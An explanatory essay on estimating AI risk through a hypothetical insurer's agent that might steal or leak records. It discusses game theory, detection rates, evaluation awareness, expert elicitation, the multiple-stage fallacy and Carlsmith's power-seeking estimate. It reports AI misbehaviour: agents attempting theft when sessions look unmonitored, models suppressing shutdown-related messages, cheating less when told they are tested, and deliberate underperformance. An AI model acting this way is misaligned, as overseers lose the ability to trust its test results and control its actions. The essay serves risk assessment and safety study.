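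The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position between the two. It found threat, vulnerability and consequence generally suitable for breaking down risk and organising information. But it said that when the three depend on each other, analysts need their joint probability and can't just multiply them. It judged only the department's methods for natural disasters adequate yet for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested the validity and reliability of the others.

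### What the alternatives give up

Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*. The defender lists the attacker probabilities consistent with what it knows, finds the largest expected loss for each defence, and chooses the defence for which this loss is smallest. In the example of the two cities, the defender chooses partial protection of both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for protecting B and 612,000 for protecting A. If the attacker turns out to be unable to investigate, this choice results in 60,000 more expected deaths than the best defence for that case.

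A worst-case analysis also does not estimate how likely an attack is. In the worst case, the insurer has an employee who wants the records and recognises every weak moment, so the chance of a theft is 80%. Under that assumption, no insurer could meet a 2% limit, even one whose employees were all honest. Worst-case analysis is better suited to comparing defences than to deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The 2008 review evaluates hypothetical attacks designed to beat the defences, and it describes the resulting estimate as conservative.

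Game theory works out what both sides would do if each responded as well as possible to the other. Suppose the insurer can watch only one of two databases each day, and a theft would cost it $2 million from the first or $1 million from the second. The insurer stops 90% of thefts from the database it watches and 10% from the other. If it always watches the first, the thief takes the second, for an expected loss of $900,000. If it picks a database at random each day and chooses the first 71% of the time, the expected loss is about $667,000 whichever database the thief targets. No other split gives a lower expected loss against a thief who knows the odds.

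That answer assumes the thief wants to cause as much loss as possible and knows how the insurer divides its time. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list several objections to game theory, including that people often don't behave as it prescribes. It usually requires each side to know what the other believes, which is unrealistic when both have secrets. It also tends to recommend expensive protection against opponents who may be less ruthless or calculating than the theory assumes.

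Their own method, adversarial risk analysis, takes only the defender's side. The analyst models how the attacker decides, puts a probability distribution on everything unknown about the attacker, and calculates how often the attacker would choose each action. For instance, the insurer might not know how much a would-be thief could get for the records, and consider anything from nothing to $500,000 equally likely. If getting caught still costs $200,000 and the team stops half of all thefts, the theft is worth trying for anyone who could get more than $200,000, which is 60% of the range. If the team stops 70%, the records must be worth about $467,000, and only 7% of would-be thieves try:

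| Thefts stopped | Would-be thieves who try | Chance that a would-be thief succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 2% |

Better monitoring cuts the risk 15-fold here, whereas an analyst who assumed the attempt rate stayed at 60% would expect the risk to fall only from 30% to 18%. But the result depends heavily on the guess about prices. If the records could be worth up to $1 million, 53% of would-be thieves would still try at the higher detection rate, and the risk would fall only from 40% to 16%. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that these calculations can be as complex as game theory, and that a wrong model of the opponent will probably lead to a disappointing outcome.

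### Does an AI agent weigh the odds?

A person who uses the insurer's agent to steal records can weigh the odds like any other thief. Joshi and colleagues expect a malicious insider to know the safeguards and plan around them. It is less clear which of these conclusions apply to an agent acting on its own.

Deterrence requires the most, because the agent must want to avoid the consequences of getting caught, have some idea of how likely they are, and have goals stable enough for this to affect what it does. A reckless agent, like the models in the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, may meet none of these conditions. With such an agent, raising detection from 50% to 70% would still cut the risk by 40% by stopping more attempts, but the insurer would have no reason to expect the agent to make fewer of them.

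The insurer could test this by telling the agent about the monitoring in half of its test runs. A lower attempt rate in those runs would suggest that monitoring deters the agent, but also that the agent may behave worse when it doesn't expect to be monitored.

Displacement can occur even when an agent has no idea how likely anyone is to notice. For example, if the insurer blocks the free storage site where the agent sent its backup, the agent may try another site or email the file, only because it is trying to finish its task.

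An agent can in effect wait for a good opportunity without patience or memory by following a fixed rule. For example, an agent that forgets everything between sessions might still try only when a session looks unmonitored. With 2,000 sessions a year, it would have many chances to find one. It would need some knowledge of the safeguards and a disposition that stays the same across sessions.

Selecting weak moments also requires that knowledge. An impulsive agent breaks rules when something provokes it, such as a blocked task, whether or not anyone is watching. For that agent, the average detection rate is reasonable if the insurer averages over the situations that provoke it. (Those situations may still be less well monitored than others because of a shared cause, without any strategy on the agent's part.)

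Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about how an opponent makes decisions "concept uncertainty", and their method allows for an opponent who doesn't think strategically. The insurer can likewise treat strategic and impulsive attempts as separate pathways and add the results. In the selection example, the chance that nobody stops an attempt is 0.80 for a strategic agent and 0.125 for an impulsive one. If both kinds of attempt are otherwise equally likely to work, strategic ones account for half of all thefts when they make up 13.5% of attempts.

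## Numbers taken from different kinds of evidence

An analyst who treats strategic and impulsive attempts as separate pathways needs numbers for both, and is unlikely to find them in a single source. Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence available for AI risk models into experiments, historical records such as incident reports, and expert judgement.

Experiments mostly inform estimates of success and detection, since testers can tell an agent to steal dummy records or stage thefts for a monitor to find. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely it is to be used in practice.

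Estimates of how often people attempt attacks, and how often they succeed without AI, usually come from historical records. Many of these records show that an attack happened but lack detail on the tools used. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. It is also getting harder to compare against attackers who lack AI, because more and more attackers have it. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring uplift may eventually require trials with recruited participants.

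Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, including much of the attempt stage and most estimates of uplift. Jackson and colleagues think reliance on experts is growing partly to compensate for evaluations that don't measure what risk models need. But experts also depend on those evaluations, because they struggle to give informed answers without test results or past incidents.

### Three accurate numbers about three populations

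Suppose the insurer estimates the risk from its agent acting on its own, using the best figure it has for each stage. From logs of ordinary use, it estimates 0.04 attempts a year. When testers told the agent to steal dummy records, it succeeded half the time. The security team staged thefts that would have worked, and stopped 80% of them. The product is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4% a year.

| Stage | What the insurer measured | What the calculation needs |
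|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Attempts in last year's ordinary sessions | Attempts in next year's sessions, including unusual ones |
| Success | How often an agent with orders to steal gets the records out | How often the agent's own attempts would work |
| Detection | How often the team stops thefts that its own staff invented | How often it stops the agent's own attempts, among those that would work |

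Even if all three figures are accurate, their product may not describe any real set of attempts. Suppose that 80 of every 100 real attempts are shortcuts, such as sending the backup to a free storage site, and only 20 are deliberate thefts like those in the tests. A shortcut often uses permissions that the agent already has, and it looks like ordinary work, so it is more likely to succeed and harder to notice:

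| | Shortcuts | Deliberate thefts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Would succeed if left alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Of these, not stopped in time | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Half of all attempts end in a leak, although the tests implied one in ten. The yearly risk is therefore 0.04 × 0.5 = 2%, which is five times the estimate and no longer below the insurer's limit.

The estimate can also be too high. An agent told to steal may try harder than one that breaks a rule in passing. If only 10% of real attempts would work, and the team stops 90% of those, the risk is 0.04%, a tenth of the estimate.

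Another problem with propensity tests is that researchers often design them to produce bad behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 simulated work settings where they could act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The first versions typically produced no such behaviour, so the researchers changed the scenarios until some appeared. They say it is unclear how well their results carry over to more natural settings. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs of such a scenario, the insurer can't use 10% as its agent's attempt rate.

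Järviniemi and colleagues recommend studying how the rate changes when one feature of the situation is changed. Across 628,653 samples, they found that giving a model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, fairly consistently increased unsanctioned behaviour. If adding a goal doubles the odds of misbehaviour in a test, the insurer might expect it to double its own agent's rate too, from 1 in 1,000 blocked sessions to about 2 in 1,000. The insurer still needs its own evidence for the starting rate of 1 in 1,000.

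Even the comparison can mislead if researchers tune the scenario under only one condition. Suppose they adjust a scenario that includes a threat of shutdown until the model misbehaves often, and then remove the threat. The rate of misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they selected the scenario for its high rate with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of conditions.

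### When the model recognises the test

A measured attempt rate can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ability to recognise tests, called *evaluation awareness*, can bias a propensity test in either direction. A model may behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

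Models are good at telling tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues had models classify 1,000 transcripts and measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect classification would score 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on a newer set of transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own runs. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, relying largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

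Models that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on awareness. Models' unprompted statements give a lower bound. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 1.2% of runs in one group of tests and 26.8% in another, but in 0.018% of real conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the share of runs with such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied distinguish internally between tests and real use.

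A model's recognition that it is being tested affects the attempt estimate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tended to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task.

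Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

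Other research found little effect, or an effect in the unexpected direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

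Because these effects vary so much, the insurer can't correct its test result by a standard factor, but it can calculate a worst case. After 10,000 clean test runs, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 3 attempts per 10,000 runs. If the agent recognises 90% of the runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, only the other 1,000 runs are informative. The bound then rises to 3 per 1,000, or 6 expected attempts over 2,000 real sessions instead of 0.6. If the agent recognises every test, the test runs provide no bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

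### What a quiet year is worth

Records from real use avoid the problem of recognised tests, but they contain only the attempts that somebody noticed. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a disposition to make one attempt a year, and a 90% chance that it never tries. A year passes and nobody notices an attempt. If the insurer would have noticed one with probability d, whether in time or later, Bayes' rule gives

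P(disposition | nothing noticed) = 0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

With d = 0.9, this is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%, so a quiet year nearly rules out the disposition. With d = 0.2, it is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%, so the same quiet year is almost no evidence against it.

The insurer therefore needs separate evidence that its detection is good. It would be arguing in a circle if it inferred that attempts are rare because the monitoring would have caught them, and that the monitoring works because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose it starts the year thinking that good monitoring (d = 0.9) and weak monitoring (d = 0.2) are equally likely. A quiet year has a 91% chance with good monitoring and a 98% chance with weak monitoring, so after a quiet year the probability that the monitoring is good falls slightly, from 50% to 48%.

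The quiet year also makes the two estimates depend on each other. The probability of the disposition is now 4.8%, and the average chance of missing an attempt is 46%. Multiplying them gives a 2.2% chance that the agent makes an attempt next year and nobody notices. The correct figure is 3.4%, because if the agent has the disposition, last year's attempt went unnoticed, which makes it 89% likely that the monitoring is weak.

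A longer record is much more informative if the misses are independent. Suppose an agent with the disposition would make an attempt every month, and the insurer has a 0.2 chance (d) of noticing each one. The chance of missing all twelve would be only 6.9%, so a year with no detected attempts would lower the probability of the disposition from 10% to 0.8%. But if d is 0.2 because monitoring covers a fifth of the possible routes, and the agent always uses the same route, twelve unnoticed attempts are no more informative than one, and the probability is still 8.2%.

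### One unknown in two places

Uncertainty about a single number can make a product too low even when the events themselves are independent. Suppose a thief has to get past two access checks of the same make, and that each fails independently of the other. The insurer doesn't know how often such checks fail, and considers 0.01 and 0.19 equally likely. The average is 0.10, so the chance that both fail might seem to be 0.10², or 0.01. But the two possible failure rates give:

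| Failure rate of each check | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.19 | 0.0361 |
| Average: 0.10 | Average: 0.0181 |

The correct answer is 0.0181, almost twice as high. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this mistake in 1981, and risk analysts call the link a *state-of-knowledge correlation*. The link exists because the insurer uses the same uncertain number for both checks, so if it is too low for one, it is too low for the other, even though no shared fault disables both.

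The gap between 0.01 and 0.0181 is the variance of the unknown rate, just as the variance of difficulty was the extra term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Relative to the product of the averages, the gap grows with the number of stages that share the unknown. With three such checks, the average chance that all fail is 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 from multiplying averages. Better data shrinks the gap, so if tests narrowed the possible rates to 0.09 and 0.11, the average chance that two checks both fail would be 0.0101.

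The same mistake occurs when a simulation draws a new failure rate for each check instead of drawing one rate per run and using it for both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* preserves some links of this kind by taking all the values in a run from one expert.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also notes that an AI system may be able to do better than it did in tests, and that the unknown size of this gap may affect every AI risk model at once. Testers may have put in too little effort, or the system may have deliberately underperformed. In the four-step theft, if the chance of success at each step is 0.6 rather than the measured 0.5, the chance of completing all four is 13%, about double the earlier estimate of 6.25%.

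### How reliable are expert estimates?

Experts can adjust for some of these problems, but their judgement can be checked against few past cases. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that specialists who also know enough about AI are rare. Good general forecasters sometimes match specialists, but it is unclear whether they could estimate how much an AI system would help with a particular step in a cyberattack.

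Language models that answer as simulated experts are cheaper and faster than human experts. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the SaferAI team checked whether such estimates made sense. The estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system could solve, and changed coherently when the team varied the attacker's skill or the target's defences. When the team used scores from two different benchmarks to describe the same AI systems, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These checks show that the estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate, because estimates that were all too high by the same amount could pass similar checks.

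The simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts, and it is unclear which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts partly based their lower estimates of uplift, relative to the human ones, on the argument that solving Cybench's competition puzzles is weak evidence of usefulness in real attacks. That argument is reasonable, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that the simulated experts were wrong.

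Jackson and colleagues also cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models could supply useful starting estimates for statistical models. However, the estimates differed from one language model to another and favoured well-documented situations, and harm from a new AI system is seldom well documented.

Using language models to estimate the risk from language models is also circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that as the models become more capable and more aware of evaluations, their estimates may become biased, perhaps strategically. They don't reject the method, since human experts are scarce, but they want researchers to validate it and combine it with human oversight.

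Expert opinion can introduce a milder circularity if an analyst counts it separately from the data behind it. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model can defeat its access controls. The model then gets a benchmark result that is ten times as likely if it can defeat them as if it can't, which raises the probability to about 9%. If experts who have seen only that result now say they are worried, the insurer has learned little more. If it treated their opinion as independent evidence of the same strength, the probability would rise to about 50%.

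### Making the numbers fit together

Staged thefts with the monitoring switched on measure success and detection together, but they may differ from the attempts the agent makes in real use. The insurer could instead find sessions in which its agent broke a rule and restart each one from just before that point, with a copy of the database as it was then and the monitoring on. In the example of shortcuts and deliberate thefts, about half of the renewed attempts would end in a leak, rather than one in ten. However, attempts are rare, so there may be few sessions to restart.

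Another remedy is to make the test conditions match real use, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated ChatGPT conversations. The rate of evaluation awareness in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate on all three of their measures. Across 60 comparisons from three model releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests with deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulations were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

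Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the agent's tool responses. At first, an AI judge comparing a simulated continuation with the real one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. Once the second model had the right version of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

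Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which may still be small enough for a rough estimate. Tests can also be built from real incidents, and OpenAI found that improving a model's results on such tests led to safer behaviour in use. It recommends that tests match real runs in both length and variety.

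The insurer should also use all the evidence to update its estimates for the agent and the monitoring in a single calculation, so that the quiet year is counted only once. Suppose the security team also plants three staged thefts that resemble real ones. If the monitoring notices all three, it is probably good, and the quiet year lowers the chance that the agent is disposed to make an attempt each year from 10% to 1.2%. If the monitoring notices none, that chance falls only to 8.2%.

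New incidents should change the estimates too. After disclosing the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence and level of confidence, so that analysts can see which assumptions a new incident or model undermines.

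The result should be given as a range that reflects the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that each of its three factors is within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product is within a factor of about 7 of the truth with the same confidence. If all three estimates are wrong together, for instance because they rely on the same test, the factor is 27. The range around an estimate of 1% a year is then 0.15% to 7% in the first case and 0.04% to 27% in the second.

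Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Similar results are reassuring, though less so if the models all use the same data. Even when the models' estimates of a risk differ, the same defence may reduce it most in all of them, and that may be enough to decide what to pay for first. Setting or enforcing a limit may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates. Both of the insurer's ranges extend well above 2%, so the insurer cannot conclude from its 1% estimate that it is within its limit.

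## Missing pathways, the number of stages, and doubt about the argument itself

The range around the insurer's 1% allows for errors in the three factors, but not for a pathway that nobody thought of or a mistake in the reasoning that connects the factors. Measuring the factors more precisely will not correct these structural errors.

### Pathways that nobody listed

The 1% is the sum of two pathways, 0.6% for people who use the agent and 0.4% for the agent acting on its own. Suppose an outside claims processor also holds a copy of the customer table and runs its own AI agent, and nobody at the insurer thought of this. If this pathway adds 1.5%, the true risk is about 2.5%, which is over the insurer's limit even though both original figures are right.

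A sum over listed pathways is therefore a lower bound on the risk, if the figures for those pathways are not too high. Jackson and colleagues report that many current AI risk models may in effect produce such lower bounds. A lower bound can still help an analyst find the worst known pathways or compare defences, but it can't show that the risk is below a limit. Jackson and colleagues also know of no objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of what attackers do. Loss of control over AI has no comparable catalogue and no history of past cases.

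Forgetting a *stage* has the opposite effect. If the thief also needs a password that only half of thieves can get, and the analyst leaves this out, the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

Past incidents give a rough idea of how much a list leaves out. Suppose the insurer wrote its list two years ago, similar companies have had 20 leaks since, and five of them followed pathways that were not on it. The listed pathways then account for about 75% of the risk, so the estimate rises from 1% to 1% / 0.75, or about 1.33%. If all 20 leaks had followed listed pathways, the unlisted ones could still account for up to 14% of the risk, because even at 14% there would be about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) that none of the 20 leaks followed one. The list has to be older than the leaks, because otherwise it may include pathways that were added in response to them. This method is also little help in estimating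 the risk from pathways that a new kind of AI system opens up.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a more systematic search. They object that assessors of AI systems tend to test selected dangers without recording why they chose them. Their method starts from a taxonomy that groups "aspects" of an AI system into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use certain tools) and impact domains (where harm could occur). Assessors ask how each aspect could contribute to harm, alone or in combination with others, and whether the harm would still occur without it.

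They consider what the agent does badly as well as what it does well. The insurer's agent is good at writing database queries, which suggests theft as a possible pathway. It may be bad at telling internal addresses from external ones, which suggests an accidental leak.

Next, the assessors trace pathways forwards from the system's aspects to possible harms, and backwards from the harms to their possible causes. The backward search is more likely to find the claims processor, because an assessor who starts from "customer records are outside the company" would ask who holds copies. A forward search from the insurer's own agent might never reach another firm's agent.

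Each pathway then gets a likelihood band and a severity band, along with a record of the assumptions behind them. The bands can span an order of magnitude, because Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that precise probabilities are possible where there is little or no historical data. Many minor pathways can still matter together. Eight pathways that each have a yearly probability between 0.01% and 0.1% add up to between 0.08% and 0.8%, and the upper figure is nearly as large as the insurer's whole estimate.

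A taxonomy helps only with hazards that fit its categories, and AI systems may fail in ways their designers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They accept that no current method can guarantee safety, and advise leaving a generous margin for unforeseen risks.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

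An analyst who worries about leaving something out may add more stages. The chain rule gives the same answer for any number of stages if every conditional probability is right. But people hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, so each extra stage tends to push the final estimate further below the right answer.

Suppose a theft by the agent would succeed half the time. An analyst splits it into equally difficult steps, but considers it overconfident to put any step above 80%:

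| Number of steps | True probability of each step | Analyst's estimate for the whole theft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 41% |
| 10 | 93% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 0.001% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this kind of mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is an estimate the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015 of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

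Trump's eventual win is weak evidence against the 2%, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence. People had learned a lot about Trump from his four victories, and a forecaster who multiplies conditional probabilities has to imagine already knowing all of it. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver didn't do this, and thinks that even people who know the rule adjust too little when the victories are only hypothetical.

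Yudkowsky lists two other causes of the fallacy. People tend to give middling probabilities, as in the table, which lets a motivated sceptic make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. They also forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, or a way to reach the outcome without it.

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was for Jeff Kaufman, who had broken down the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) will work into about 30 probabilities. One reader explained why it is hard to condition so many probabilities on the success of earlier steps. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival.

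In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk) accepted that people can misuse the method. Other readers complained that the word "fallacy" blurs the difference between using stages and using them badly, and one found none of the alleged errors obvious in Kaufman's post. Kaufman later produced a version that left out the stages that seemed very likely to succeed. This is a sensible precaution, because dropping a stage whose true probability is 98% makes the product about 2% too high, while keeping it and cautiously estimating it at 90% makes the product about 8% too low.

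### Carlsmith's six conditions

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI dates from April 2021. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. Carlsmith named six conditions, all of which had to hold:

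| Condition | Probability, given those above |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and act becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
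| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%, which takes only a small increase at each stage. Six equal stages give a total of 5% if each is 61%, and 10% if each is 68%. Halving the gap to 100% at every stage in the table, so that 40% becomes 70% and 80% becomes 90%, raises the total from 5% to 29%.

Two of Yudkowsky's three complaints have little force here, because Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities and the conditions are broad enough to cover many routes (the fifth, for instance, doesn't say how humanity loses power). The complaint about middling probabilities is harder to dismiss. Four of the six figures lie between 40% and 65%, which could be a fair reading of the evidence or a habit of caution, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

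In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the report as clear and well reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure much too low. The two differ partly because they set up the problem differently. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that every condition must hold for the catastrophe to happen, while Soares's is disjunctive, so any one of several conditions is enough. The piece treats both as simplifications, since a real disaster might require either A and B together or C alone.

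There are no logical grounds for preferring either form, because each can be turned into the other. If a catastrophe requires all six conditions, safety requires only that one of them fail. But the form affects what people think of, and their habit of giving middling probabilities then lowers the estimated risk in one form and raises it in the other. Giving each of six requirements a 60% probability makes the probability of catastrophe 5% if they are requirements for catastrophe, but 95% if they are requirements for safety.

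*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many ways for something to go wrong can inflate the overall risk estimate. If someone lists five independent ways and gives each a modest-sounding 30%, the implied probability that at least one happens is 83%.

The choice should depend on what happens when a condition fails. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith's breakdown is about avoiding a catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. For the insurer, a year without a successful theft doesn't end the danger if the same agent and the same thieves are still there the next year. A constant 1% yearly risk adds up to 26% over 30 years.

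### Whether splitting the question helps

Stages show where people disagree. Two of the insurer's analysts might both estimate the yearly risk at 1%, one from 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 and the other from 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2. The first thinks that attempts are rare but often competent, the second that they are common and mostly hopeless. If the insurer asked only for the total, it would conclude that they agreed. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the funder asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report for rough probabilities on the grounds that even these are better than words like "plausible". A reviewer who rejects the 5% can then point to the condition responsible. (As Fabien Roger objected to the SaferAI team, agreement on the stages can also hide disagreement about how to combine them.)

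It is less clear whether splitting a question makes the answer more accurate. The SaferAI team could point to older research in which it did. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who had taken part in a large forecasting study called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters split questions into stages "all the time" without anyone considering it inaccurate. That counts against calling the method a fallacy, but it is one person's memory of unusually good forecasters, and it doesn't compare their split and unsplit forecasts.

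The answer probably depends on how the errors are related. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each of six stages, and by a factor of 5 on a direct estimate of the total. If the errors at the stages are independent, many will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7, which is better than the direct estimate. If the forecaster is too low at every stage, the product will be too low by a factor of about 11. Yudkowsky is in effect claiming that this second case is common.

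An analyst can check for this by asking for both the stage probabilities and the total probability, preferably on different days. If the stage probabilities multiply to 1% and the direct estimate of the total is 15%, at least one of these figures is wrong, and it is worth finding out which before using either.

### When most simulated risks are low

Combining several people's uncertain estimates can produce another misleadingly low figure. Suppose a catastrophe has six stages, and half of the experts put every stage at 10% while the other half put every stage at 90%. For each run of a simulation, the analyst picks an expert at random for the first stage, another for the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers:

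| Stages at 90% | Share of runs | Risk in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | 34.4% | less than 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.07%, but the mean is 1.6%, more than 20 times as high. Low and high answers don't cancel in a product, because one stage at 10% cuts the result by 90% and no later stage can exceed 100% to make up for it. More than half of the mean comes from the single run in 64 that has all six stages at 90%.

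The risk can be substantial even when the median is low. If the insurer were one of 1,000 similar companies, half with a yearly leak risk of 0.01% and half with a risk of 20%, they should expect about 100 leaks a year, or 10% on average. The geometric mean of the two risks, another measure that gives low values more influence, is only 0.45%, or four or five leaks a year. A company that doesn't know which half it is in should put its own probability of a leak at 10%, and a policy priced at 0.45% would bring in far too little to cover the expected claims.

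In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this kind of sampling to ask why nobody has found alien civilisations. They needed the whole distribution, because the expected number of civilisations can be enormous even if there is a large chance that there are none, and that chance explains why we haven't found any. In a model of catastrophe, however, each run already produces a probability, so the chance of the catastrophe is the mean over the runs.

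The spread still helps in deciding what to investigate. If the insurer's risk is either 0.01% or 20%, a test that could distinguish the two would be far more useful than a better estimate of the average.

Picking experts separately for each stage also assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one stage is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. In this example, the same experts are pessimistic about every stage. If each expert's answers are kept together, the optimists' stages multiply to one in a million and the pessimists' to 53%, so the mean is about 27% instead of 1.6%. Mixing answers from different experts makes sense if their errors at different stages are unrelated. If the experts disagree about one thing that affects every stage, such as how capable AI systems will be, it makes sense to keep each expert's answers together.

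### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is itself a conditional probability. It is the chance of the event *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. Let X be the incident and A the statement that the argument is sound. An incident can happen with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

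Applying the chain rule to each term gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a consultant calculates that the insurer has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its records this year. If there is a 1% chance that the consultant's argument is wrong, and a 1% risk of a leak if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

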